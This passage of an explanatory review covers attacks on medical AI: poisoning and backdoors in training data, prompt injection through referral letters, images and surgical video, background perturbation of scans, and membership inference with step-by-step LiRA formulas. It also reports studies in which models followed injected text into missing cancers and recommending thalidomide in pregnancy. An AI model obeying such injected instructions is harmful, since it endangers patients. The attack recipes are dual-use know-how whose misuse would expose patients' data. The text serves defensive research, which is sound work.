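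Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that their eight attack scenarios are hypothetical. In one, 200 to 500 recruits would visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms, so that automated note-takers fill the records with false patterns. This would cost $20,000 to $200,000. The team rated its confidence in five scenarios as "medium" and in three as "low". None received "high", which was reserved for scenarios with direct support from healthcare-relevant experiments.

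The detection times are also expert estimates, and they vary within the paper. Detection commonly takes 6 to 12 months according to the abstract, 6 to 24 months according to the results section, and often 12 to 24 months or more according to the conclusion. There has been no confirmed attack on a deployed clinical model, so there is no measured delay to check these estimates against.

### Records, filters and retraining

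The easiest way for a defender to improve security is to keep provenance records, which show who contributed, labelled, and later changed each image. These records don't stop a trusted insider from contributing poisoned data. But once someone finds one poisoned image, the developer can remove everything else from the same person and retrain. Provenance also makes quotas possible. If an attack needs 250 images and no account can add more than 100 without review, the attacker needs at least three accounts. Abtahi and colleagues observe that institutional archives often lack such records. They also warn against assuming that a model is safe because the hospital built it, since hospital staff can poison the data and the model usually starts from someone else's pre-trained network.

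Filtering the data works best against crude poison. A second doctor can catch false labels by re-reading the images, but this is expensive at low poisoning rates and misses clean-label poison, whose labels are correct. If 250 of a million images are poisoned, a random audit of 10,000 has a 92% chance of including at least one and would include two or three on average. If honest mistakes affect 1% of the labels, the same audit also turns up about 100 of those, and nothing distinguishes the malicious labels from the mistakes.

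Software can look for unusual training samples. A filter that rejects unpredictable text can easily catch the random tokens in Souly's poisoned documents, though the team notes that such filters also reject legitimate but unusual text. Alber's false articles would be harder to filter because they read like ordinary medical writing. For images, developers can check how the network's inner layers respond to each training sample, since poisoned samples may produce different responses from others with the same label. An attacker who knows the filter can design poisoned samples to evade it.

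Retraining on trusted data can remove some backdoors without anyone finding them first. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, a few extra training passes over a small clean dataset disabled backdoors in classifiers of flowers and everyday objects, with no loss of accuracy. The backdoors in Souly's language models faded much more slowly, and the vaccine misinformation was hard to correct. A hospital with a modest set of carefully checked X-rays could reasonably retrain its model on them as a precaution, but it couldn't confirm that a backdoor was gone without knowing the trigger.

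### Robust aggregation

In federated learning the server can replace the average with a rule that outliers affect less, such as the median. Suppose four honest hospitals propose changes to one weight, and a fifth hospital is malicious:

| Fifth hospital | All proposed changes | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00, 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| Crude attacker | −0.90, 0.00, 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 | −0.164 | 0.01 |
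| Careful attacker | 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.016 | 0.01 |

Taking the median of the hospitals' changes limits a crude attacker to a small shift, but a careful attacker can get the same shift by sending a value identical to an honest hospital's, and can repeat this over millions of weights and many rounds. The median also discards honest but unusual changes along with malicious ones. These include changes from a cancer centre with unusual patients, so the shared model may learn less about rare diseases.

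Abtahi and colleagues call robust aggregation inadequate against sophisticated attackers, yet later name it as the primary defence for their federated scenario. These statements are consistent if hospitals treat robust aggregation as a minimum defence that stops careless attacks. They also propose differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the model.

In a federated project, local checks could be more effective than the central rule. The paper gives the example of a 50-hospital project in which 250 of one hospital's 20,000 samples are poisoned. These make up only 0.025% of the whole collection but 1.25% of that hospital's data, and its staff are allowed to look at the images.

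### Comparing several models

If only one of several models has a backdoor, the others should disagree with it when the trigger appears. Abtahi and colleagues propose a framework called MEDLEY that relies on this. Models from different vendors, with different designs and ages, analyze the same case, and the software shows the clinician any disagreement.

A single disagreement between models would reveal little. The team estimates that expert radiologists ordinarily disagree on 3% to 5% of cases. If models disagree on 4% of 100,000 X-rays, ten X-rays with a trigger would be hidden among about 4,000 harmless disagreements. MEDLEY is therefore meant to look for patterns, such as a sudden rise in disagreement about one group of patients. That might catch a broad attack, but an attack meant to cause a wrong reading for one patient would leave no pattern.

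The models must also fail independently. Many medical models share public archives and pre-trained networks, and if the shared part is poisoned, all of them may give the same wrong answer. Similarly, comparison with older versions cannot reveal poisoning that began before the oldest version in the set.

Abtahi and colleagues mark all eight of their MEDLEY configurations "unvalidated". They have not assessed computing requirements or clinical feasibility, and they list the number of alerts, the false-alarm rate and the burden on clinicians as open questions. A useful first test would be to plant known backdoors in some of the models, mix triggered X-rays into a normal caseload, and count how many of the triggered X-rays clinicians investigate.

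## Attacks on medical language and image-text models

An attacker who can't reach a language model's training data may still control some of the model's input in daily use. For example, a hospital's language model that summarises patients' histories processes letters and notes from outside the hospital. If one of them contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

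Clinicians already use such assistants in patient care. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) sorted about 80,000 requests to Scout, a tool that searches and summarises patient records. Of these, 74,437 (92.5%) concerned direct clinical care.

### Why a model can mistake a letter for an order

A language model works on a single sequence of tokens. Before each answer, the surrounding software joins the developer's standing instructions (s), the clinician's question (q) and the patient's documents (r) end to end. The model then computes

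P(next token | s, q, r)

adds a token and repeats. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give their own instructions priority over text in documents. That priority is only a learned tendency, and nothing in the calculation prevents words in r from acting as instructions. A well-written database program, by contrast, receives commands and patient data through separate channels, so nothing in the surname field can run as a command.

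Malicious instructions are harder to filter out of medical documents because these documents also contain many legitimate instructions. A discharge letter may contain instructions to stop a drug or repeat a blood test, and a useful summary has to include them. A filter that deleted every instruction would also remove much of the treatment plan.

Image-text models, or vision-language models, accept pictures as well as text. One network converts patches of the picture into lists of numbers, which join the same sequence as the words. These models can read writing inside a picture, which helps when an ultrasound machine prints measurements on the image but also lets an attacker write instructions there.

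### Where hostile text can enter

Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, distinguish direct injection, in which the user's own prompt carries the hostile text, from indirect injection, in which the text arrives in something else the model reads. Both can happen in a hospital:

| Route | Who could place the text | Why staff might miss it |
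|---|---|---|
| Referral letter or imported note | The sender, or an intruder in the sender's system | They want a summary because they have no time to read the file |
| Web page or online guideline | Anyone who can edit it | The model opens the page, and they see only the answer |
| Scan from an outside clinic | The clinic, or anyone who handles the disc | The lettering is tiny or faint |
| The clinician's question | A malicious browser extension | The extension changes the question after the clinician sends it |
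| Live video from an operation | An intruder between the camera and the model | The text resembles ordinary device information |

An attacker needs only ordinary language, not the model's weights or the gradient calculations used in pixel-level attacks. The text can be placed in a file's metadata or written in characters that take up no space on the screen.

Someone who can edit a referral letter could falsify the blood results in it or insert an instruction to the model. The instruction can do more damage because it may change how the model processes all its other input, including genuine evidence from other sources.

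### Written instructions in cancer images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, used hostile text to try to make image-text models overlook cancer. They tested 18 images of confirmed malignant lesions: three each of liver CT, liver MRI, liver ultrasound, skin photographs, endoscopy and stained tissue. They put the text in the written prompt, in the image itself, or in another image shown just before it. Text in images was easy to see, low in contrast or very small. The team ran every combination three times.

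A physician scored each answer 1 if it missed the lesion and 0 otherwise, ignoring standard disclaimers. Refusals also scored 0, as did answers stating that the disease had been ignored as instructed. The team defined attack success as the miss rate with injection minus the miss rate without it.

| Model | Lesions missed, no injection | Lesions missed, injection | Reported attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
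| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The difference in the first row is slightly off, and the group sizes in the results add up to 509 attacks, though the paper gives a total of 594. Subtracting the rates also makes the attacks look weaker than counting changed answers would. GPT-4o found 78% of the lesions without an attack, and that rate fell by 67 points under injection, so injection hid at least 86% of the lesions the model could otherwise find. The equivalent figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 48%.

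Faint lettering worked about as well as plain lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core. On Claude 3 Opus, the miss rate fell from 69% with plain lettering to 14% with faint lettering, which is below the model's 35% miss rate with no injection. The model probably couldn't read the faint text, and the gap between 14% and 35% roughly indicates how much results vary with so few images.

Two defences did little for three of the four models. A sentence asking for ethical behaviour cut the success rate of injections on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but didn't clearly help the others. A second copy of the model, told to look for malicious content and correct the first answer, also failed to protect those three.

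The physician knew which answers came from attacked images. Every image showed cancer, so the study couldn't test whether injection also causes false alarms. Newer models have since replaced all four.

### Tests on newer models

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up by some of the same researchers. It used 100 short surgical videos and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding, polyps or a gauze sponge. The attacks put false information in the prompt or displayed it on the video.

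| Accuracy | No attack | Text in the prompt | Text throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |

Text that appeared only at the start or end of the video still reduced accuracy by 7 to 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 21 to 26 points for OpenAI's o4-mini-high.

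The team also tested ten clips with no bleeding. When the video carried a false report of bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 70% to 3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 90% to 67%. Asking the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before answering raised Qwen's accuracy on bleeding clips under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

Zhang and colleagues also found errors in these intermediate assessments, and concluded that injection disrupts the model's perception and not only its final answer. But the model generates the assessments after processing the injected text, so it may have detected the blood and still produced steps that fit the injected answer.

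Injection also works on medical advice. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated patients asking three inexpensive commercial models for treatment in 12 scenarios. Some injections adapted to the patient's situation to recommend an unsuitable remedy, such as an opioid for a cough. Others supplied invented studies or guidelines that favoured dangerous drugs, including thalidomide in pregnancy. The team ran each scenario three times per model with injection and three times without, for a total of 216 dialogues.

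The models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of 108 attacked dialogues (94.4%) and in 4 of 108 dialogues without an attack. Two exchanges later, the unsafe advice persisted in 75 of the attacked dialogues. The attack failed in all three thalidomide dialogues with Claude 3 Haiku but succeeded in every one with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The paper reports success in 33 of 36 dialogues with extremely high potential harm and 42 of 45 with high potential harm, but its list of scenarios implies 45 dialogues in the first group and 36 in the second. The paper probably swapped the two results, and correcting this would change each rate by less than two percentage points.

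In October 2025 the team repeated the thalidomide scenario five times on each of three flagship models, with the hostile text in the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed all five times, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed four times. Five failures out of five are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere above about 48%, and the test covered only one conversation about one drug. The results still show that using a newer, larger model is not a sufficient defence.

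The threat in this experiment was malicious code in the patient's browser. Such code could often rewrite the model's answer on the screen, so the result is more informative about the models than about the most likely attack on a patient. The result is more worrying for tools that read outside documents, where an attacker controls the input but not the display. None of these experiments included a flagship model released in 2026.

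### Image changes that steer a written report

An attacker can also influence an image-text model without legible writing. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, published in April 2026, present an attack called MedFocusLeak that changes only the background of a medical image:

1. A segmentation program outlines the area that matters for the diagnosis, and the attack leaves it alone.
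2. The attack picks ten square patches in the background.
3. Over 300 steps, it adjusts their pixels by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. The aim is to make four public image networks represent the picture much as they represent a target built from a white image with a false diagnosis written on it.
4. A second term in the loss shifts attention, the weight a model gives each part of the image as it writes, from the diagnostic area to the background.

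With A<sub>d</sub> and A<sub>b</sub> for the total attention on the diagnostic area and the background, the attack minimises

L = L<sub>match</sub> + λ · log(A<sub>d</sub> / A<sub>b</sub>)

where L<sub>match</sub> falls as the image's representation approaches the target's, and λ sets the weight of the attention term. The attacker then submits the image to a different model and relies on transfer.

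The team used 1,000 images with known findings from three public collections: MIMIC-CXR for chest X-rays, SkinCAP for skin images, and MedTrinity for CT, MRI, mammography and ultrasound. A model the paper calls "GPT 4.0" compared each target model's reports on the clean and altered images and scored how much the diagnosis had changed. It penalised implausible changes, such as describing an X-ray as an MRI scan.

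MedFocusLeak scored 0.79 on InternVL, 0.75 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.68 on BioMedLlama-Vision, a medical model. On GPT-5 it scored 0.46 to 0.51 for chest X-rays, skin images, mammograms and MRI scans, compared with 0.37 to 0.43 for the best earlier attack on each image type. The judge compared each report with the one the model gave without the attack, not with the true diagnosis. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half the diagnoses were wrong, and an attack that happened to correct a mistake could also score well.

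Some of the reporting on MedFocusLeak is unreliable. According to the paper's text, the attack nearly doubled the best earlier result on GPT-5, from 0.225 to 0.408 on a measure that combines misdirection with image similarity. But the main table lists an earlier attack at 0.33, which makes the improvement about 24%. The ultrasound columns for GPT-5 and BioMedLlama-Vision are also labeled "predicted", so their values may not be measurements.

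Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated 30 cases per imaging type on five-point scales. It is unclear from the wording whether each of the three attack methods had its own 30 cases or all three shared the same 30.

| Average rating | MedFocusLeak | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in the text (5 = likely serious error) | 3.94 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Image quality (5 = looks like the original) | 3.5 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
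| Overall attack | 3.75 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The image ratings don't support Ghosh and colleagues' claim that their attack is stealthy enough to deceive human experts. On their scale, 3 means noticeable changes in an image that is still interpretable, so a rating of 3.5 is only halfway from there to 4. The attack's limit of sixteen brightness levels is also large, since earlier attacks defeated medical classifiers with a limit of one. A radiologist might well notice the altered background, but that would not protect an automated system that no one supervises.

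### Scoring harm in free text

A written answer can contain the right diagnosis and a dangerous dose, so marking it correct or incorrect isn't enough. Researchers write a rubric, a list of criteria with grades, and have people or another model apply it. They must also choose the grade at which an attack counts as successful.

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) presents a benchmark of 9,697 items, most of them harmless or ambiguous questions. Of the 1,226 attacks, 644 place the hostile text in the user's question and 582 in a document supplied with it. The team tested 13 models and graded answers from 0 to 4 by the severity of the likely harm. They reported the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked answers with a severity of 2 or more, and the clinical harm event rate, which is the share with 3 or more.

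The choice of threshold can reverse a comparison. In this invented example, each model answers 100 attacked questions:

| | Severity 2 | Severity 3 or 4 | Attack success | Clinical harm event rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 10 | 50% | 10% |
| Model B | 5 | 30 | 35% | 30% |

Model B resists more attacks but gives three times as many severely harmful answers. In the real tests, hostile documents caused a larger share of moderate failures than hostile questions did. Defences that lowered attack success did not always lower severe harm. In the benchmark, the model has already retrieved the hostile document, so the measured rates overstate the risk in a system that would rarely retrieve it.

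Two people can read the same answer differently, so studies report agreement between raters. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Lee, Jang and Choi report a kappa of 0.62 from a check of 300 responses with two clinicians. Kappa would have that value if the two agreed on 81% of answers and chance alone would give 50%. This is reasonable agreement but leaves many disputed cases. Ghosh's team reports a kappa of 0.82 for its three interns, but Cohen's formula handles only two raters, and the team doesn't explain in the paper how it combined the three interns' ratings.

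### When a model acts as the judge

Clinicians can't grade tens of thousands of answers, so most large studies use a language model as the judge. In the *MPIB* tests, 27.2% of the judge's 8,515 verdicts were unusable because they didn't follow the required format. *MPIB* counted these as unsafe. That is a cautious choice for a safety test, but the totals therefore include about 2,300 answers counted as harmful without a valid grade.

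On attacks through documents, two alternative judges agreed with the main judge about severe harm in 75% and 78.5% of sampled cases. The main judge's ranking of the 13 models by severe harm correlated at 0.86 with one alternative's ranking but only 0.46 with the other's, where 1 would mean the same order. A hospital that used such a ranking to choose a product might choose a different one if the ranking came from a different judge.

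Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, argue that variance and worst scores reveal clinical risk better than averages do. Red teaming means deliberately looking for a system's failures. Their framework, published in June 2026, gives 11 models 690 clinical scenarios with complications such as missing facts, contradictions or changed patient demographics. It mostly tests reliability under awkward conditions, not resistance to an attacker. Scores run from 0 to 1, and these are five of the models:

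| Model | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.051 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.070 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.948 | 0.068 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.091 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.208 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.1 has one of the best average scores but failed at least one scenario completely, and a high average wouldn't help a patient in that situation. The lowest score is fragile, though, because it depends on one answer out of 690 and on the judge grading that answer correctly. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 tie on this measure. The lowest score can also only stay the same or fall as a test grows, so lowest scores from tests of different sizes aren't comparable. The share of answers below an agreed safety limit would still focus on bad outcomes but depend less on a single grade.

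GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models under test, and researchers have found that model judges can favour their own output. Clinicians reviewed 760 responses, about 10%, including all the high-risk scenarios. They found that the judge overrated sympathetic answers that left out an essential safety step, in cases such as suicidal thoughts and chest pain. It also missed some cases in which a model changed its recommendation with the patient's demographics for no clinical reason. Clinicians did not check the other 90% or so of responses for these errors. All the study's researchers work for John Snow Labs, a company that sells medical AI.

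An attacker can also exploit a judge directly. The judge is a language model that reads the answer under review, so any hostile text repeated in the answer becomes part of the judge's input.

### Models that can search records and write orders

An agent is a model connected to other software, so it can act on its own mistakes, whereas a model that only writes text needs a person to act on them. Bettelheim reports a survey of 250 officials in which 28% of health organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. In addition, 72% said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from the IT department. Imprivata, a digital security company with an interest in the results, commissioned the survey.

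Goh and colleagues recommend least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Software outside the model should check every requested action against a list of permitted ones, and a clinician should approve any change to a record. Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, suggests access that expires after a set time. Applied to a hospital assistant, these principles could look like this:

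| Permission | What an injected instruction could cause | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Search all records | Disclosure of other patients' data | Access only to the record the clinician has open |
| Edit a record | A false allergy or an altered drug list | Drafts that a clinician must approve |
| Place orders | The wrong drug, dose or test | Approval, plus fixed checks on identity, dose and laboratory results |
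| Send messages or open web pages | Patient data leaving the hospital | A short list of permitted recipients and sites |
| Permanent login | Misuse long after the task ends | Access that expires with the task |

These limits hold even if the injection completely succeeds, because they don't depend on the model detecting the attack. For example, if an assistant can't open a second patient's record, instructions injected through a referral letter can't make it leak that record.

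Permissions can't stop a harmful action that falls within the agent's job, such as ordering the wrong dose for the right patient. The remaining safeguard is the clinician's approval, which is weaker if the agent also writes a persuasive justification, since physicians often followed a conversational AI that was steering them towards harm. An approval screen that shows the original laboratory value next to the proposed order would let clinicians check the order without relying on the agent's justification.

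Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested whether automated judges could help. She started with 193 correct runs on a simulated record system and made 416 copies with one error each, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. Six models then judged the runs. A judge that flags everything would catch every error, so she measured the difference

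Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

which is 0 for such a judge and 1 for a perfect one.

| What the judge saw | Δ when the error left the final answer unchanged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | −0.01 | 56% |
| Plus the agent's actions | 0.49 | 44% |
| Plus the record system's responses | 0.81 | 7% |

In the first two rows, the judge was given a general instruction to assess the run, and in the third it was asked to check each step. Changing the instruction made little difference to the results in the first two rows. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't improve overall detection, and it made judges worse at detecting when an agent had misreported a value, perhaps because the reasoning made the false value seem credible. A hospital that uses a judge should therefore show it the raw record without the agent's explanation.

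The benchmark's original grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check. Model judges combined with a rule-based checker detected 97% of the errors. The detection rate would probably be lower in real use, because the checker's rules cover many of the kinds of error that Ghafouri planted. The two agents that supplied most of the correct runs passed the original grader on only 48% and 45% of their attempts, so hospitals would need such checks even without attacks. An attacker who knew the rules could still choose a harmful order that satisfies them all, such as a normal dose of a drug that the patient doesn't need.

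## Finding out whose records trained a model

A model that works as intended can still reveal something about the patients whose records it was trained on. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data.

Proof that a patient's record helped train a model can reveal a diagnosis if everyone in the training data had the same disease. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests how well immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data had cancer, so proof that a person's blood test was included shows that the person had cancer, even though an ordinary blood test alone doesn't. In Technical University of Munich's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI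 models* (2026), Knolle imagines a recovered cancer patient whose insurer obtains this information and charges more, for reasons the patient may never find out.

Membership in a broader dataset reveals much less, as Ben Glocker, one of the researchers, explains in an article by Ntumba for Imperial College London. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) likewise argues that detecting membership is not a privacy risk in itself. A developer can therefore start by asking what membership would reveal that the patient's record does not. If a model was trained on everyone a large hospital had X-rayed, membership would reveal little more than the hospital's name.

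Removing patients' names doesn't prevent the attack, because the attack uses the medical content. *De-identification is not enough* reports an AUC of 0.79 for an attack on a model trained on de-identified clinical notes, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Models tend to be slightly more confident about records they trained on, so the simplest attack flags every record with a low loss as training data. But a very clear X-ray gives a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested this attack on a classifier of everyday photographs. The attack was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable.

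Their likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, instead asks what confidence would be normal for this particular record:

1. The attacker gathers data similar to the target model's and trains many comparison models, half of them with the record and half without it.
2. Each comparison model gives its confidence p in the record's correct label. The attacker converts this to φ = ln(p / (1 − p)), because the converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
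3. The attacker calculates the mean μ and variance σ² of φ for each half.
4. The attacker submits the record to the target model and converts its confidence in the same way.
5. The attacker divides the height of one bell curve at that value by the height of the other:

Λ = N(φ; μ<sub>in</sub>, σ²<sub>in</sub>) / N(φ; μ<sub>out</sub>, σ²<sub>out</sub>)

6. If Λ exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

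Suppose φ averages 3 (a confidence of 95%) in comparison models trained on a certain X-ray and 1 (73%) in those trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the target model's confidence is 96%, φ is 3.18 and Λ is about 10.5, which means that a model trained on the X-ray is about 10.5 times as likely to have that confidence as one that wasn't.

A version of the attack that needs less computation uses only comparison models trained without the record, and checks only whether the target model's confidence is unusually high compared with theirs. The attacker can then train all the comparison models before choosing a victim.

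### Guessing on average, certain about a few

A membership attack's true-positive rate is the share of people in the training data whom it flags as members, and its false-positive rate is the share of people outside the data whom it flags as members. Carlini and colleagues recommend setting the attack's threshold so that the false-positive rate is very low, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and reporting the true-positive rate at that setting.

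An invented example, adapted from one of theirs, shows why. Suppose that half of 20,000 people are in the training data. Attack A identifies 100 of that half with certainty and does no better than chance on everyone else. Attack B does slightly better than chance, by the same margin for every person.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 20,000 | 10,050 | 10,050 |
| Accuracy | 50.25% | 50.25% |
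| Wrong accusations made while correctly flagging 100 people | 0 | About 99 |

Attack A exposes 100 people, while attack B is useless. A has a true-positive rate of 1% at a false-positive rate of zero, meaning it identifies 1% of the people whose records trained the model without wrongly flagging anyone else. Its accuracy is nevertheless close to that of random guessing.

The same thing happened in real tests. On one collection of photographs, the simple loss attack and LiRA, Carlini and colleagues' attack, had similar accuracy (59.4% and 63.8%). But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss attack found none of the training images and LiRA found 8.4%.

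### Measuring the risk to each patient

Even a true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is an average over everyone in the data, so it doesn't show how exposed a particular patient is. Patients often contribute several records, which gives an attacker more chances. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022), an attack on a clinical language model had an AUC of 0.900 using single notes and 0.992 using all of a patient's notes.

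Knolle and colleagues measured the risk patient by patient in seven datasets:

| Dataset | Type of record | Records | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 224,313 | 64,539 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 377,110 | 65,379 |
| EMBED | Mammograms | 360,159 | 19,429 |
| FairVision | Retinal images | 28,542 | 28,542 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | Skin photographs | 16,523 | Unknown |
| PTB-XL | Heart traces | 21,799 | 18,869 |
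| MIMIC-IV-ED | Emergency department records | 418,007 | 201,213 |

For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. Every record was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from the other 100. They scored each record x by

AUC(x) = Φ( (μ<sub>in</sub> − μ<sub>out</sub>) / √(σ²<sub>in</sub> + σ²<sub>out</sub>) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result is the chance that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that wasn't. For the invented X-ray above, it is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92.

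A patient's score is the highest among that patient's records, because an attacker needs to recognise only one. Taking the highest score slightly exaggerates the risk. With 100 models on each side, an unexposed record's score has a standard error of about 0.04, so a woman with 18 mammograms might score 0.57 by chance, but not 0.95, which Knolle and colleagues treat as near-perfect success.

In every dataset, a small group of patients was far more exposed than the rest, even though the attack did about as well as guessing on average across all records. This happened despite the team's steps to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones.

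Larger models exposed more patients. The skin photographs gave the clearest figures:

| Network | Image width in pixels | Share of images with near-perfect attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 64 | None |
| Larger convolutional network | 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer | 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same vision transformer | 128 | 1 in 10 |

Knolle and colleagues attribute the trend to model capacity, roughly the amount a network can store. But the biggest increase, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, came when the same network received more detailed images. Image detail may matter at least as much as network size, and clinical products often use images much larger than 128 pixels across. The skin collection has no patient identifiers, so the team had to treat each photograph as coming from a different person. Attacks on the larger networks were also more successful for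 CheXpert's chest X-rays, though less so than for skin.

### Who is most exposed

The team also compared the most exposed 1% of records with each full dataset. In the emergency department data, records of Black patients were 31% more common in that 1% than in the full dataset. Records of patients with cancer were 18% more common, and those of patients insured by Medicaid, the American public programme for people on low incomes, were 126% more common.

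Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were nearly 13 times as common in the top 1% as in the whole dataset, and those of extremely dense breasts were more than eight times as common. The models had learned to predict only breast density, without being given the tumour findings.

Rarity probably explains part of this. A model can learn what an ordinary mammogram looks like from thousands of examples, so leaving one out changes little, but it may have to memorise details of an unusual mammogram. Groups that made up less than a fifth of a dataset accounted for most of the large excesses, but the correlation between group size and risk was only weak to moderate.

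### What the attacker needs

The attack assumes that the attacker has three things:

- **Access to the model.** One query is enough if the answer includes a confidence score. The attacker doesn't need the weights.
- **The person's record.** The attacker also needs its correct label. A stolen file could supply both.
- **Comparison models.** These work best if they resemble the target and learned from similar data.

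The attack generally became weaker when the attacker had only part of the record, but some patients still had high scores and remained exposed. For the emergency department data, Knolle and colleagues blanked out all but 20 of 64 items, leaving age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. For heart traces, they kept only one of the 12 channels.

An attacker may need only one ready-made comparison model, which an ordinary computer could run. The team used one with a newer method to attack two public chest X-ray models, with AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. However, the training images came from one hospital and the rest from another, so the attack may partly have told the hospitals apart. A real attacker could face the same mixture, but the scores don't measure recognition of individual patients alone.

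If a product returned only "disease" or "no disease", the attacker wouldn't have the confidence score this method compares. But other attacks work from the label alone, and clinicians would lose a useful indication of how certain the prediction was. Federated learning doesn't help, because the attack targets the finished model.

### How often an accusation would be right

A score of 0.95 doesn't mean that 95% of accusations are correct. If both bell curves are equally wide, an attack with this AUC has a true-positive rate of 50% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose the attacker screens 1,000 people who are all this exposed, and 10 of them were in the training data. The attack correctly flags 5 and wrongly flags about 10, so two accusations in three are false. If 500 of the 1,000 had been in the data, it would correctly flag 250 and wrongly flag only 5. With π for the share of screened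 people who were in the data, the general formula is

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates.

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that earlier tests exaggerated the danger by assuming that half of the candidate records were in the training data. Those tests also set the threshold using the target model's own training data, which an outside attacker wouldn't have. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the attack on photographs, traffic signs and purchase records. On one set of photographs, stronger measures against overfitting reduced the true-positive rate from 10.3% to 2.7% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and adding a pre-trained starting network reduced it to 0.5%. When the target model used only the stronger measures, the thresholds came from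 comparison models, and 1% of candidates were in the training data, the attack's precision averaged 67% and varied widely.

They also found that retraining the models changes a lot of the people an attack flags. This is a problem for a hospital that wants to protect only its "vulnerable" patients after a single test. Knolle's scores are steadier because they draw on 200 models.

These results make the attack weaker evidence that a named person's records trained the model, but they don't contradict Knolle's finding. Jebreel and Sánchez measured success across whole datasets, and overall success can be low even if a few people are easy to recognise. An insurer might also act on a suspicion that is right one time in three.

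### Differential privacy

The limit that differential privacy places on any one record's influence has an exact definition. Let M be a training method that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget, which is unrelated to the perturbation budget that shares its symbol. A smaller ε means stronger protection. δ is a tiny allowance for failure, often less than one divided by the number of records.

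The definition directly limits membership inference. If S contains all the models for which an attack would answer "member", then the formula becomes

true-positive rate ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can have a true-positive rate much above 0.27%. With ε = 7, the limit is over 100%, so the formula gives no guarantee at that false-positive rate.

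Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing the training algorithm. At each step, the algorithm calculates a separate gradient for every record in the batch, shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit, sums the gradients and adds random noise to the total. Shrinking the gradients limits each record's effect on the model, and the noise hides the effect that remains.

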